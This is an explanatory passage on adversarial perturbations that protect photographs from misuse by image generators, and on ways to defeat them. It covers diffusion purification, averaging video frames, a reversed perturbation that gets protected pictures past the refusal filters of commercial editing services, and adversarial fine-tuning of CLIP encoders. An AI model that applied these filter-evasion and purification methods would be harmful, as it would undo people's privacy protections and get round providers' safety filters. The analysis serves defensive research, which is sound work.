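Zhou and colleagues emphasise that a noticeable gap in quality remains. In their examples, DiffPure added strange patterns and streaks of light to the videos, while GrIDPure and Noisy Upscaling failed to restore the details of the face. Diffshortcut's face-reconstruction program produced a vivid face that differed from the person's. The researchers conclude that nobody could use these videos directly for malicious purposes, and that the person's privacy therefore remains protected.

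The same results can be read less favourably. The two best purifiers removed 80 to 90 per cent of the damage on both measures, and a misuser will choose the best one. The remaining damage may come from purification itself, which changes any photograph, but the comparison did not include purified versions of the unprotected photographs. If those also gave an FVD near 490, none of Dormant's own effect would remain after DiffPure.

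Even then, an owner would gain something, because the misuser has to accept the damage the purifier causes. Small errors may not matter much when copying a style, which is present in all 18 training pictures, but an animation depends on the face in a single photograph, and a purifier that slightly redraws the face can change who it seems to be. This may explain why purification looked more successful in the study of artists' styles. However, better generators should make better purifiers. Hönig and colleagues found that DiffPure improved significantly with a more recent model than the one in Mist's original evaluation.

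Zhou and colleagues also considered a misuser who has several protected photographs of the same person. They took five protected video frames, interpolated between neighbouring frames and averaged the four results. This reduced FVD to 729 and FID to 163, leaving about 37 and 54 per cent of the rise. Averaging works because separately computed perturbations partly cancel. If they were unrelated and each interpolation weighted its two frames equally, averaging would reduce the perturbation to about 47 per cent of its original size. Averaging frames of a moving person also blurs the person, which may account for some of the remaining damage.

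### Removing a perturbation with the same encoders

In *MIRAGE*, the most effective way to get a protected picture past the commercial filters is to add a second perturbation rather than restore the original. The opponent uses four public image encoders to move the picture away from the forbidden content. This is the owner's method with the sign reversed, and it used the same budget of 16/255 but 2,000 steps instead of 5,000.

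| Countermeasure | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning by a local image editor | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| Second perturbation, refusals only | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Second perturbation, refusals and spoiled edits | 47.9% | 14.6% | 12.5% |

(The text of the paper gives 12.5 per cent as the refusal rate for Gemini and Grok, which doesn't match its own table.)

The first row shows a form of purification in which the researchers asked FLUX.2 Klein to remove the noise from each picture, then sent the result to the commercial service. More than half of the pictures still triggered a refusal, so the second perturbation was far more effective than generic cleaning.

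The opponent has the easier task because they only have to push the photograph out of the region that filters associate with explicit images, whereas the owner had to push a harmless photograph into it. Most positions in the encoders' vector space are harmless, so the opponent's task resembles an untargeted attack, which usually transfers better than a targeted one. Like the owner, the opponent also benefits from transfer, since both rely on what public encoders have in common with the hidden filter.

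The second perturbation also has a drawback. On GPT-Image-2, the judge found that for many of the accepted pictures, the person no longer looked the same after editing. This was rare on Gemini and Grok.

The researchers consider a local editor the strongest countermeasure, because someone who uses one does not have to pass the commercial filters.

### The owner has to act first

All these countermeasures benefit from coming after the perturbation is fixed. The owner computes it once, before posting the photograph. Anyone who downloads the photograph can then choose a purifier, a generator and a training procedure, or keep the file until better tools exist. Hönig and colleagues consider this disadvantage inherent in protective perturbations, which would have to work against methods that someone chooses later, knowing about the protection.

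The developers of Glaze and Mist updated both tools after Hönig and colleagues had finished their study, but the same countermeasures still worked. The researchers then disclosed their results to the developers, and Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. A new version can protect pictures that an artist has yet to publish, but not copies that a forger has already saved.

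A provider can also break a protection unintentionally by changing how it crops or resizes uploads, or by replacing the encoder or filter, and outsiders may never learn of the change. *MIRAGE* warns of such silent changes and takes its final numbers from a rerun of all its experiments on 10 June 2026. A measured protection rate therefore describes the service as it was on the test date, and a posted photograph may stay online for years after that.

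Timing mostly favours someone who attacks a vision-language model, because they can compute a new image whenever the provider changes something, and the attack has to work only once. But an attacker who leaves an image on a web page for some future system to process faces the same uncertainty as the owner of a photograph.

### Training the encoder to resist

A developer can change the encoder so that small perturbations affect it less, instead of cleaning the images. The usual method is adversarial fine-tuning. For each training image, the developer runs PGD against the current encoder to find a harmful perturbation, then updates the weights to reduce the harm.

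Two versions for CLIP differ in how they define harm. TeCoA, from 2022, uses images with class labels. It looks for the perturbation that most weakens the match between an image and the caption for its class, and trains the image encoder to restore the match. FARE, the method proposed in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. With f as the original encoder and f′ as the retrained one, it solves

minimise E[ max ‖f′(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ] over the weights of f′, with the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

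The inner part is almost the same objective that attackers use to push an image's vector away from its original value. The outer part trains the encoder to give a perturbed image the vector that the original CLIP gave to the clean one.

Since the new vectors stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the retrained encoder into an existing model such as LLaVA without training the connector again. TeCoA has no term that keeps the vectors close, so they may move to places that the old connector handles badly. Both methods tend to reduce accuracy on kinds of unaltered images that the training didn't cover, because an encoder that ignores small changes also ignores some real detail.

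If training kept the distance between f′(x + δ) and f(x) below r for every permitted δ, the image's similarity to any target vector of length one could differ from its original value by at most r. In AttackVLM, image matching raised the similarity to the target caption from 0.142 to 0.302, which would be impossible for an encoder with r below 0.16.

The bound also covers transfer, because a perturbation from an unknown surrogate is one of the permitted δ and can't do more harm than the worst one. An encoder that withstands the best white-box attack at a given budget therefore withstands any transferred perturbation within that budget. Training with PGD doesn't guarantee this in practice, because PGD finds only some of the harmful perturbations, and only for the training images.

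In *Robust CLIP*, transferred perturbations failed against a retrained encoder, but their budget was only 4/255. M-Attack and its successors allow 16/255, and the same encoder may still fail against these larger perturbations.

Earlier work on classifiers is also a reason for caution. Adversarially trained classifiers that resisted most momentum attacks in 2017 failed against combined methods two years later. However, they had not trained on the worst perturbations for their own weights, so they were probably easier to fool than an encoder trained with FARE.

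Publishing a hardened encoder may also help attackers, since Jiang and Chen found that an adversarially trained classifier was a better surrogate than an ordinary one. If this holds for CLIP, a retrained encoder would protect the models that contain it but give attackers a better surrogate against all the others.

Hardening affects both uses of perturbations. If a provider retrained its safety filter to stop people from disguising forbidden pictures as harmless ones, it would probably also weaken MIRAGE, which disguises harmless pictures as forbidden ones.
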